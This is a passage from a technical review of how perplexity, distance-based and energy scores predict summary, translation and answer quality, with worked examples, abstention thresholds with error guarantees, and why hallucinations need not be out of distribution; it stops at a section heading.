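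Refusing every unfamiliar input is too broad a rule. Human raters scored the BBC summarizer nearly as high on CNN and Daily Mail articles (an average of 0.624 out of 1) as on BBC articles (0.698), but much lower on Reddit stories (0.450) and SAMSum conversations (0.376). In an equal mix of the four, refusing everything except BBC articles withholds 75% of outputs and gives an average score of 0.698. Refusing only the Reddit stories and the conversations withholds 50% and gives an average of 0.661. Withholding the extra 25% therefore raises the average by less than a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. Neither rule removes the poor summaries of BBC articles.

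### How well perplexity predicts quality

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between several scores and the human ratings, where a larger positive number means a better predictor. The entailment score comes from a separate model that estimates whether the summary follows from the article. The last two rows combine perplexity with RMD, the relative distance of the model's hidden states from the training data.

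| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Logistic regression detector, input | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
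| Perplexity and output RMD, rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and RMD, linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity is a modest predictor of quality on BBC articles, and its correlation with quality falls as the inputs become less familiar. But the raters marked only 100 summaries from each collection. With a sample of that size, a score unrelated to quality would still give a correlation between roughly −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of cases. The figures for Reddit and SAMSum are within this range, so they are consistent with no relation. The drop from 0.256 to 0.186 could also easily be due to chance.

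The table also shows that how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs can be a poor guide to how well it predicts quality. Logistic regression on the input separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles almost perfectly, but its score had almost no correlation with quality within either collection. The entailment score was worse than chance at the same detection task, with an AUROC of 0.440, yet it predicted quality better than perplexity did in all four collections.

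The decline is milder in translation, where Ren and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs from each collection and measured quality with BLEURT. Perplexity's correlation with quality was 0.309 on familiar sentences and between 0.222 and 0.227 on medicine, the Koran, information technology and subtitles. The correlation was higher than on familiar sentences for the legal texts, the three news collections and the Reddit comments, ranging from 0.337 to 0.389. Perplexity can therefore help rank translations within a collection even when it fails to detect that the collection is unfamiliar. For example, it was worse than chance at detecting subtitles, but its correlation with the quality of their translations was 0.227.

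### Combining perplexity with distance

Ren and colleagues combined the two kinds of score in two ways. The simpler one replaces each score with its percentile rank and adds the ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{RMD}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N} \times 100$$

Here $R(x)$ is the position of an output in a list of $N$ outputs, counted from the least suspect. Ranks put the two scores on the same scale, as in this example with three outputs:

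| Output | Perplexity | RMD | Perplexity rank | RMD rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 50 | 33.3 | 100 | 133.3 |
| B | 1.6 | −30 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| C | 3.0 | −10 | 100 | 66.7 | 166.7 |

An operator using perplexity alone would withhold A last, even though its RMD is far higher than the others'. With the combined score, the operator would withhold C first and B last. Ranks also discard how far apart the values are, so A would get the same sum if its RMD were 5,000. To score a single new output, the operator needs a stored list to rank it against, and the result depends on what that list contains.

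The other method is a linear regression that learns how much weight to give perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. The researchers trained it on a random 10% of the data to predict BLEURT for translation and ROUGE-1 for summarization. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human reference. That 10% probably included examples from the unfamiliar collections. If so, the regression had the advantage of training on quality scores for those collections, which an operator facing a new kind of input would not have.

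On the pooled summaries, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for output RMD, and 0.415 and 0.422 for the two combinations. In translation, the rank sum with input RMD raised the pooled correlation from 0.286 to 0.361. The rank sum also gave the two copyright notices described in the introduction the highest combined scores among the CNN and Daily Mail examples. The three examples with the lowest combined scores all had a median rating of 4 out of 5.

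The differences look smaller when measured by the area under the quality-against-abstention curve. For summaries, the area was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with output RMD, 0.478 with the rank sum and 0.481 with linear regression, so the combined scores improved on perplexity by 4% to 5%. These areas are hard to interpret on their own because they probably cover only part of the range of abstention rates. The rated summaries average 0.537, so withholding outputs at random should give an area of about 0.537 over the full range, and every reported area is lower.

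In translation, the area was 0.627 with perplexity, 0.623 with input RMD and 0.647 with their rank sum. RMD gave better results than perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. An operator who can withhold only a small share of translations would therefore do better with perplexity than with RMD, and better still with the combination.

### How pooling inflates a correlation

A score can have a high pooled correlation with quality without predicting quality within any collection. Suppose two collections have four outputs each, and every output in the first is better than every output in the second. A score orders all 16 pairs across the collections correctly, but only three of the six pairs within each collection. It therefore orders 22 of the 28 pairs correctly, and the pooled correlation is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, although the correlation within each collection is zero.

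Input RMD comes close to this pattern. Its correlation is near zero on three of the four collections and 0.133 on the fourth, but 0.336 when they are pooled. Output RMD rises from 0.053 on BBC articles to 0.385 on the pooled set, so much of its usefulness may also come from separating news articles from stories and conversations. Perplexity also has a higher correlation on the pooled set than on any single collection.

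However, the objection applies only partly to output RMD. Within Reddit and within SAMSum, output RMD had correlations of 0.214 and 0.314 and ranked summaries better than perplexity did, which an ability to tell collections apart cannot explain. The clearest evidence for combining the scores comes from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the correlation was 0.186 for perplexity, 0.177 for output RMD, and 0.350 for the two combined. On BBC articles the combination did no better than perplexity, and on Reddit and SAMSum it did worse than output RMD. All of these comparisons are uncertain because each collection has only 100 ratings.

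Telling collections apart still helps an operator whose users send a mixture of inputs, because some kinds of input lead to worse outputs on average. How much it helps depends on the mixture. The rated summaries came equally from the four collections, but if 95% of a service's inputs resembled BBC articles, both outputs would come from that group in about 90% of all pairs, and output RMD barely predicts quality within that group.

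### Ambiguity and lack of training data

Ren and colleagues use a distinction from research on classifiers to explain why combining the scores helps. They interpret perplexity as reflecting ambiguity or noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), as when an article has several good summaries, and distance as reflecting a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty). This fits Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiment, in which an English–German model copied a French sentence that had a low perplexity-based score but a high distance.

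A model may spread its probability over many continuations because the input is ambiguous or because the model has seen too few examples to know which continuation is right. Both raise perplexity, so the perplexity of a single model can't distinguish them. Malinin and Gales needed an ensemble to separate the two causes.

Output distance has a similar problem, because it may also respond to bad writing, whatever the cause. That could partly explain why output RMD predicts quality on SAMSum.

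A large distance also does not mean that the model will make a mistake. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news item or the purpose of a bank customer's message. They measured the distance from each input's hidden states to those of the nearest familiar examples, instead of using a Gaussian. A predictor based on distance alone had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 at separating wrong choices from right ones. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the familiar data. Adding distance to a predictor based on the option probabilities made its results less reliable under shift. Ren and colleagues studied a different distance and a different task, but these results weaken the general claim that distance shows what a model doesn't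 know.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that hidden states averaged over a whole sequence may be useless for estimating uncertainty in large language models. It instead computes a Mahalanobis distance for each generated token and combines the distances. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep confidence as the main score but adjust it using the geometry of the model's internal representations, which they take to show how much the model's knowledge shaped the response. They report that 75% of the answers their system gives are correct.

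### Thresholds with a guarantee

A quality-against-abstention curve compares scores but does not tell an operator where to set the threshold. Several recent methods choose one that keeps the error rate among the answers shown below a target, with a stated level of confidence. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any uncertainty score, including perplexity and the energy score:

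1. Collect questions with known answers, run the model on them, and record each answer's score and whether it is wrong.
2. Fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds in advance.
3. For each threshold $t$, count the answers that score at or below it, $n(t)$, and the share of them that are wrong, $\hat{R}(t)$.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
5. Use the highest threshold whose bound is no greater than the target, or abstain on everything if there is none.

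The simpler of their two bounds, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

$$B(t) = \hat{R}(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2\,n(t)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the target is 10%, $\delta$ is 0.1 and there are 20 candidates. A threshold that accepts 500 answers, of which 10 are wrong, has an observed error rate of 2% and a bound of 9.3%, so it passes. A higher threshold that accepts 600 answers, of which 24 are wrong, has an observed rate of 4% but a bound of 10.6%, so it fails. The other bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution. It is below 7% for the same 600 answers, so it would allow the system to show more of them.

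Dividing $\delta$ among the $K$ candidates matters because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits this division and takes its candidates from the calibration scores, so their proof does not cover the procedure as written.

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score may cause the system to withhold most or all of its answers. The guarantee applies to the error rate over all the answers shown, so some kinds of question can have a much higher rate than others. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the calibration questions and future questions come from the same distribution, and that the model and its decoding settings stay the same.

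### What happens to guarantees under shift

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied a threshold of this kind to multiple-choice science questions. Their score was the negative log-probability of the chosen option, which ranks answers as perplexity would if each answer were a single token. Without distribution shift, the three models' average error rates among the answers shown were between 5.4% and 7.0%, below the target of 10%. The error rate exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although $\delta$ was 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Another possible cause is that they searched 100 thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them.

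When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the standard method exceeded the error target in up to 47% of trials. Salem and colleagues propose separate thresholds for different groups of questions. In 500 trials without a shift, this method never exceeded the target with the two stronger models, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. The operator has to define the groups in advance. Changing the prompt also disrupted the guarantee until the researchers recalibrated.

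Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs for each of two Qwen3 model sizes, or 27 tests per size. They calibrated the thresholds on familiar data and two other datasets, with a target error rate of 10%. The learned score combines the entropy, the highest probability, the gap between the top two options and the number of options.

| Model | Score | Inputs answered | Errors among answers | Tests above the target |
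|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | Highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

A threshold on the highest probability may transfer poorly between tasks because they have very different numbers of options, from a handful to 77. But some shifts also make the ranking of choices by confidence less reliable, which no threshold can fix. On the banking messages and a set of financial news posts, the smaller model's most confident 5% of choices were still wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

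With the energy score, the procedure found no acceptable threshold for either model, so the system abstained on everything. The score also ranked wrong choices as safer than right ones in 75% to 80% of pairs. These results are not a fair test of the energy score in general, because Saeed and colleagues computed it from option scores that were already log-probabilities. Their version therefore measured the total probability the model gave to the listed options and did not depend on the level of the raw logits.

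Distribution shift sometimes does less damage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark for factual accuracy in long answers, and applied them to another such benchmark, FactScore. Error rates were higher than on LongFact but broadly in line with the targets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on separate data but claims no guarantee under shift.

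Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, avoid assuming a fixed distribution by adjusting the threshold during use. For each question, the system draws a threshold at random from a fixed list, favoring those that have worked well so far. It then shows its answer or replies "I don't know", and the user gives a thumbs up or down. If the system showed the answer, it uses the feedback to update every threshold that would have let the answer through.

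Their guarantee concerns the number of errors above the target over $T$ questions:

$$\mathcal{V}_T = \sum_{t \,:\, \text{answered}} (e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\alpha$ is the target error rate. With a target of 10%, 130 errors in 1,000 answers give an excess of 30. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of $T$, even if an adversary chooses the questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 raises the limit on the excess tenfold but cuts the limit per question to a tenth. The guarantee covers the whole period, so the system can still make many errors just after a sudden shift. The guarantee also depends on accurate feedback. If users approve a fluent but false answer, the calculation counts it as correct.

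## Why a hallucination need not be out of distribution

Using an OOD score to detect false answers relies on an argument with three steps:

1. Models hallucinate where their training data were thin.
2. Thin data lead to low likelihood, and so to high perplexity or a high energy score.
3. A high score is therefore a sign of hallucination.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) suggests, as an intuition, that a model may hallucinate rarely on inputs like its training data and more often on unfamiliar ones.

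Even if the first two steps hold, they imply only that hallucinations get high scores. The third step does not follow, because true answers might get high scores too. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions concern topics thinly covered in the training data, and the model correctly answers 300 of these and all of the other 600. A detector that flags all 400 catches every false answer, but three out of four flags are false alarms. The conclusion also requires that thin data mostly lead to false answers and that high scores have few other causes.

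### Four kinds of answer

The table compares four kinds of answer to a question. The energy column assumes that energy tracks how familiar an input is, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

| Question and answer | Ideal OOD score | Ideal score for false answers | Expected perplexity | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and true: the capital of France is Paris | Low | Low | Low, if there is one usual wording | Low |
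| Familiar misconception: people use 10% of their brains | Low | High | Low, because the claim is common | Low |
| Rare and true: the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear | High | Low | Low if the model memorized the fact, otherwise higher | High |
| Rare and invented: a wrong birthday for a little-known person | High | High | High if many dates seem equally likely, low if a pattern favors one | High |

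Perplexity can distinguish the invented birthday from a memorized fact even when their energies are equal. Suppose each of the 365 dates is a single token with a logit of 5, and all other tokens are negligible. The perplexity is then 365 and the energy is −10.90. A perfectly memorized fact, with one token at a logit of 10.90 and the rest negligible, has the same energy but a perplexity of 1.

The two ideal scores differ on misconceptions and rare truths. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, a perfect OOD detector has an AUROC of 0.5 at finding false answers. But if 100 answers consist of 57 familiar truths, 3 misconceptions, 20 rare truths and 20 inventions, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.80. A good result on one set of questions may therefore depend on how often its familiar answers are true and its unfamiliar ones false.

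### Errors that ordinary training produces

Sparse training data causes some hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They prove that such errors can follow from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, even if that text contains no falsehoods. Their proof treats the model as a classifier of statements. Half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. They show that

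$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training distribution, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model's probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will generate false ones.

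The classifier in this proof is a likelihood detector, so a model that rarely generates falsehoods must also be good at rejecting random ones. Likelihood may still fail to identify the model's own hallucinations, because the model gave those enough probability to generate them, while it gives most random falsehoods very little.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. This is the share of training examples whose question appears only once. With $N$ training examples, the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

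$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is now the number of wrong answers per question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a $\delta$ of zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. This is the best theoretical support for linking hallucination to thin data.

Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as only one of several causes of hallucination. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute this mainly to the model's limitations, because a related model that reasons step by step counts letters reliably. Counting letters is difficult partly because language models process tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. Models also copy falsehoods from their training text.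 More training text that repeats a misconception would make it more probable and lower its perplexity.

Some theoretical work does not count falsehoods copied from training data as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement the document distribution can produce, whether or not it is true. A detector that succeeds by this definition may still accept every common misconception.

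The way benchmarks are graded gives developers a reason to let models guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point. If developers train models to do well on tests without such penalties, operators have more guesses to detect.

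### When a pattern supports an invented answer

A guess can have low perplexity if a pattern in the training data points to it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise a program chose the value at random. The surname therefore doesn't help predict the attribute at $\rho = 0$ but usually determines it at $\rho = 0.9$.

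They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 10,000 of the profiles, each written in 50 different ways, and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers. To test detection, they took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create people who were not in it. The models answered questions about the birthplaces of both groups. A detector had to separate facts about the original people from the answers about the new ones, which were all hallucinations.

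Suppose there are 100 possible cities, each a single token, and the model matches the training distribution. At $\rho = 0$ it gives every city a probability of 0.01 for a new person, so its answer has a perplexity of 100. At $\rho = 0.9$ it gives the city linked to the surname a probability of about 0.90, so that answer has a perplexity of 1.11. A perfectly memorized fact has a perplexity of 1, which is close enough that small errors in the model's probabilities could hide the difference between the two.

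Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention-based score, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. They did not test the energy score. Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most could not "maintain reasonable precision". The detectors failed in the same way on SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, after further training on the profiles. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to one attribute, and perplexity's AUROC collapsed from near 1.0 as the link became stronger.

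They also fine-tuned models to reply "I don't know" about unknown people. Strong correlations made this less effective, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

The experiment shows that the phrase "thin data" is ambiguous. The training data contain nothing about the new people but a great deal about others with the same surnames. If "thin" means few data about the particular fact, these hallucinations do occur where data are thin, but their likelihood is still high. If it means few data about similar inputs, the data are not thin and the model hallucinates anyway. Either way, one of the first two steps in the argument fails.

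Training a model to ignore such correlations could make it less useful. Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified classifier in which some regions of the input space have a strong pattern and others have random labels. As the training set grows, a version that generalizes well becomes confident throughout the patterned regions, even on new inputs. A version that only memorizes its examples is easy to monitor because it gives no confident answer to new inputs, but it cannot generalize. The proof concerns kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks, so it applies only indirectly to real language models.

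They tested existing models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. To measure how strongly the entities in a question and its answer were associated, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. In two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the detectors performed worse as this association increased. On the fifth of questions with the strongest association, most detectors were barely better than chance.

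One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one. The study of SimpleQA is weaker evidence than the experiment with surnames, because strongly associated questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

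Models can also give confident wrong answers to questions they are able to answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt without changing the meaning of the question. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting hallucinations had high certainty. To check that the models contained the correct information, the researchers altered the models' internal activations, which removed up to 22% of these hallucinations but less than 8% of those on questions the models consistently got wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found that the same confident errors recurred in different settings.

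### True answers that look uncertain

The second step in the argument fails in the other direction when a true answer has a high score for reasons unrelated to thin data. One reason is that the answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

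Suppose the model is 99% sure of the answer and splits that probability equally among three wordings, so each has a probability of 0.33. If "Paris" is one token, its perplexity is 3.03. If the longest wording has six tokens and only the first is uncertain, its perplexity is 1.20, even though the model is equally sure of the fact. If a false answer has only one usual wording, a single token with a probability of 0.6, its perplexity is 1.67, so it looks safer than the one-token answer "Paris".

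Competing wordings raise perplexity but can lower the energy score. One opening token with a logit of 10 gives an energy of −10, while three such tokens give −11.10. If the highest logit stays the same, a true answer that can begin in several ways therefore looks less suspect at that step, but so does an invented one.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning to remove the effect of wording. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

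Pretraining may remove simple errors in confidence. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, lowering the probability of its favored answer on those questions would reduce the training loss. To make that correction, the model must be able to predict the meaning of its answer before it starts generating. Some parts of this explanation have been proven, and others are conjecture.

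This evidence partly supports using uncertainty to find false answers, provided the uncertainty is about meanings instead of strings of tokens. But the explanation applies to questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it could fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence can distinguish false answers from correct ones. A model that has 70% confidence on every question and answers 70% correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

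### What post-training changes

Developers usually train a base model further before they release it. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that receive a high reward. Both can make the model's probabilities correspond less closely to its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the language model Mistral 7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning encourage calibration because they penalize a model for giving low probability to the response in its training data, while preference training has a different objective. Across the model families the researchers tested, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

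Step-by-step reasoning can cause the opposite error, where a correct answer is rejected because too few samples agree on it. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up a fairly small share of the samples.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning can also harm calibration. The amount of harm depended on the data, and training for more steps usually made it worse. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, reduced the harm.

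Some of the harm may be easy to reverse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a model that seemed badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on several tasks, which suggests that the training had mainly exaggerated differences in confidence. The researchers warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

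An overconfident score can still rank answers as well as a calibrated one. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the gap between their logits is 1 on one question and 2 on another. Its confidence is 0.73 and 0.88 at temperature 1, and 0.60 and 0.69 at temperature 2.5. The order is the same, so the AUROC is too, but a threshold of 0.7 accepts both answers at temperature 1 and neither at 2.5. With more than two options, or answers of several tokens, changing the temperature can change the order as well. An operator who replaces a base model with its post-trained version therefore needs to choose a new threshold and check whether the ranking has changed.

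Post-training may also make a model more sensitive to how a question is phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording questions changed the answers of Llama 2-Chat more than those of its base model. An uncertainty score based on one phrasing may then depend more on the prompt than on the fact. More recent methods make calibration part of the training objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct answers for agreeing with other samples and incorrect ones for disagreeing.

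### Unsupported summaries and false answers

In summarization, the usual concern is content that the article does not support. While a model that answers a question from memory may invent something because it lacks data, a summarizer may add unsupported details because it has seen plenty of data about the subject, as when BART supplied Jean-Claude Juncker's first name and title. More training text about Juncker would make those details more probable and lower their perplexity.

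Unsupported content could therefore be more common in summaries of familiar articles, although this example alone cannot establish that. The BBC training summaries also contain unsupported details, so a model that imitates them well will add such details when it summarizes ordinary BBC news, even if neither the article nor the summary is out of distribution.

Perplexity also cannot show where a detail came from. A model might give "Jean-Claude" a probability of 0.95 because the name appears in the article or because it memorized the name, and the perplexity would be the same in both cases. Recomputing the probability without the article could help separate the two, but it would not show whether the detail is true.

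Whether an added detail is a fault depends on the task. Gumaan notes that any addition is undesirable in translation and faithful summarization, while a conversation may benefit from additions as long as they are true. The terminology also varies. Unlike Maynez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for failures to retrieve or use external information and "intrinsic" for errors in the model's stored knowledge. By their definition, a false birthday recalled from memory is an intrinsic hallucination even though there is no source document to contradict.

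### Borrowing the test instead of the score

A narrower parallel with OOD detection avoids many of these objections. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) adapts a statistical procedure that Magesh and others developed for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In both problems, the operator has examples of normal behavior but does not know what failures will look like. The normal examples in OOD detection are familiar inputs, while those in hallucination detection are questions that the model answers correctly. The procedure therefore does not assume that hallucinations come from unfamiliar questions.

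The researchers combined four scores, which did not include perplexity or the energy score. Each compares 20 sampled answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, and alpha semantic entropy groups the answers differently. The spectral score represents similarities between answers as a graph and uses the graph's eigenvalues to measure how much the answers vary. Lexical similarity measures how many words the answers share.

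For each score, the procedure compares the new question with a calibration set of $n$ correctly answered ones. If $m$ of those score at least as high, the new question has a conformal p-value of

$$q = \frac{1 + m}{1 + n}$$

A small p-value means that few correctly answered questions look as suspect. With 1,000 calibration questions, 29 of which score at least as high, the p-value is 0.030. The procedure sorts the p-values of the $K$ scores from lowest to highest and flags the question if, for any position $j$,

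$$q_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false alarm rate and $\epsilon$ allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, an $\alpha$ of 10% and an $\epsilon$ close to zero, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.030, 0.033, 0.035 and 0.200. The lowest two are above their limits, but the third is below 0.036, so the procedure flags the question. Several moderately suspicious scores can thus count as much as one extreme score.

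The researchers tested four language models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the models.

| Score | CoQA, detected at 10% false alarms | TriviaQA, detected at 10% false alarms | CoQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 50.5–56.7% | 75.9–86.6% | 0.811–0.851 | 0.920–0.948 |
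| Alpha semantic entropy | 56.3–71.3% | 77.8–90.4% | 0.826–0.899 | 0.929–0.961 |
| Spectral score | 61.1–68.1% | 84.8–89.5% | 0.843–0.892 | 0.943–0.959 |
| Lexical similarity | 40.0–72.8% | 29.6–57.3% | 0.787–0.904 | 0.851–0.884 |
| All four combined | 57.2–71.0% | 81.7–90.9% | 0.829–0.914 | 0.936–0.966 |

The combination had the highest AUROC for three of the four models on both datasets. The spectral score alone was better for the fourth, Mistral 7B, which is why the spectral score's lowest result is higher than the combination's in every column. Combining scores is most useful when an operator does not know which score suits a new model. For example, lexical similarity was the best detector for two models on CoQA but the worst for every model on TriviaQA.

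The researchers' labeling rule probably made detection easier. They counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference answer. Answers that match the same reference tend to agree with each other, and the four scores measure that agreement. A question with 15 correct answers and five different wrong ones counts as a hallucination.

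The procedure guarantees a limit on false alarms if the calibration set is large enough, but Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge that 1,000 questions are too few for a strong guarantee. They also set the formula's overall multiplier empirically to reach a false alarm rate of 10%, so their results do not test the guarantee.

The procedure accepts any score for which higher means more suspect, so an operator could add perplexity or the energy score. Recalibration would limit false alarms, but it would not make either score better at detecting a confident misconception. The four sampling scores have a similar weakness with answers that are wrong in the same way every time.

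## How perplexity and energy perform on hallucination benchmarks

In most tests of hallucination detectors, researchers ask a language model questions with known answers, and a grading rule marks each generated answer as right or wrong. The detector scores every answer without access to the reference answers, and the AUROC measures how well those scores rank wrong answers as more suspect than right ones. These tests count any wrong answer as a hallucination, whether the model invented a fact, misread a passage or made a mistake in arithmetic.

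*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the energy score to test whether a traditional OOD method can detect hallucinations. The experiments use LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and OPT 6.7B, which are now several generations old, on four sets of questions. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, so mistakes are mostly failures of faithfulness. Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory, so mistakes on them are failures of factuality.

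They graded the answers automatically in two ways. The first uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. The score is $2L/(a+b)$, where $L$ is the number of words in that series, $a$ the number in the answer and $b$ the number in the reference. An answer counts as right if it scores above 0.5. The second uses a separate model to turn both texts into vectors and accepts the answer if their cosine similarity is above 0.9.

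### Results for the two baselines

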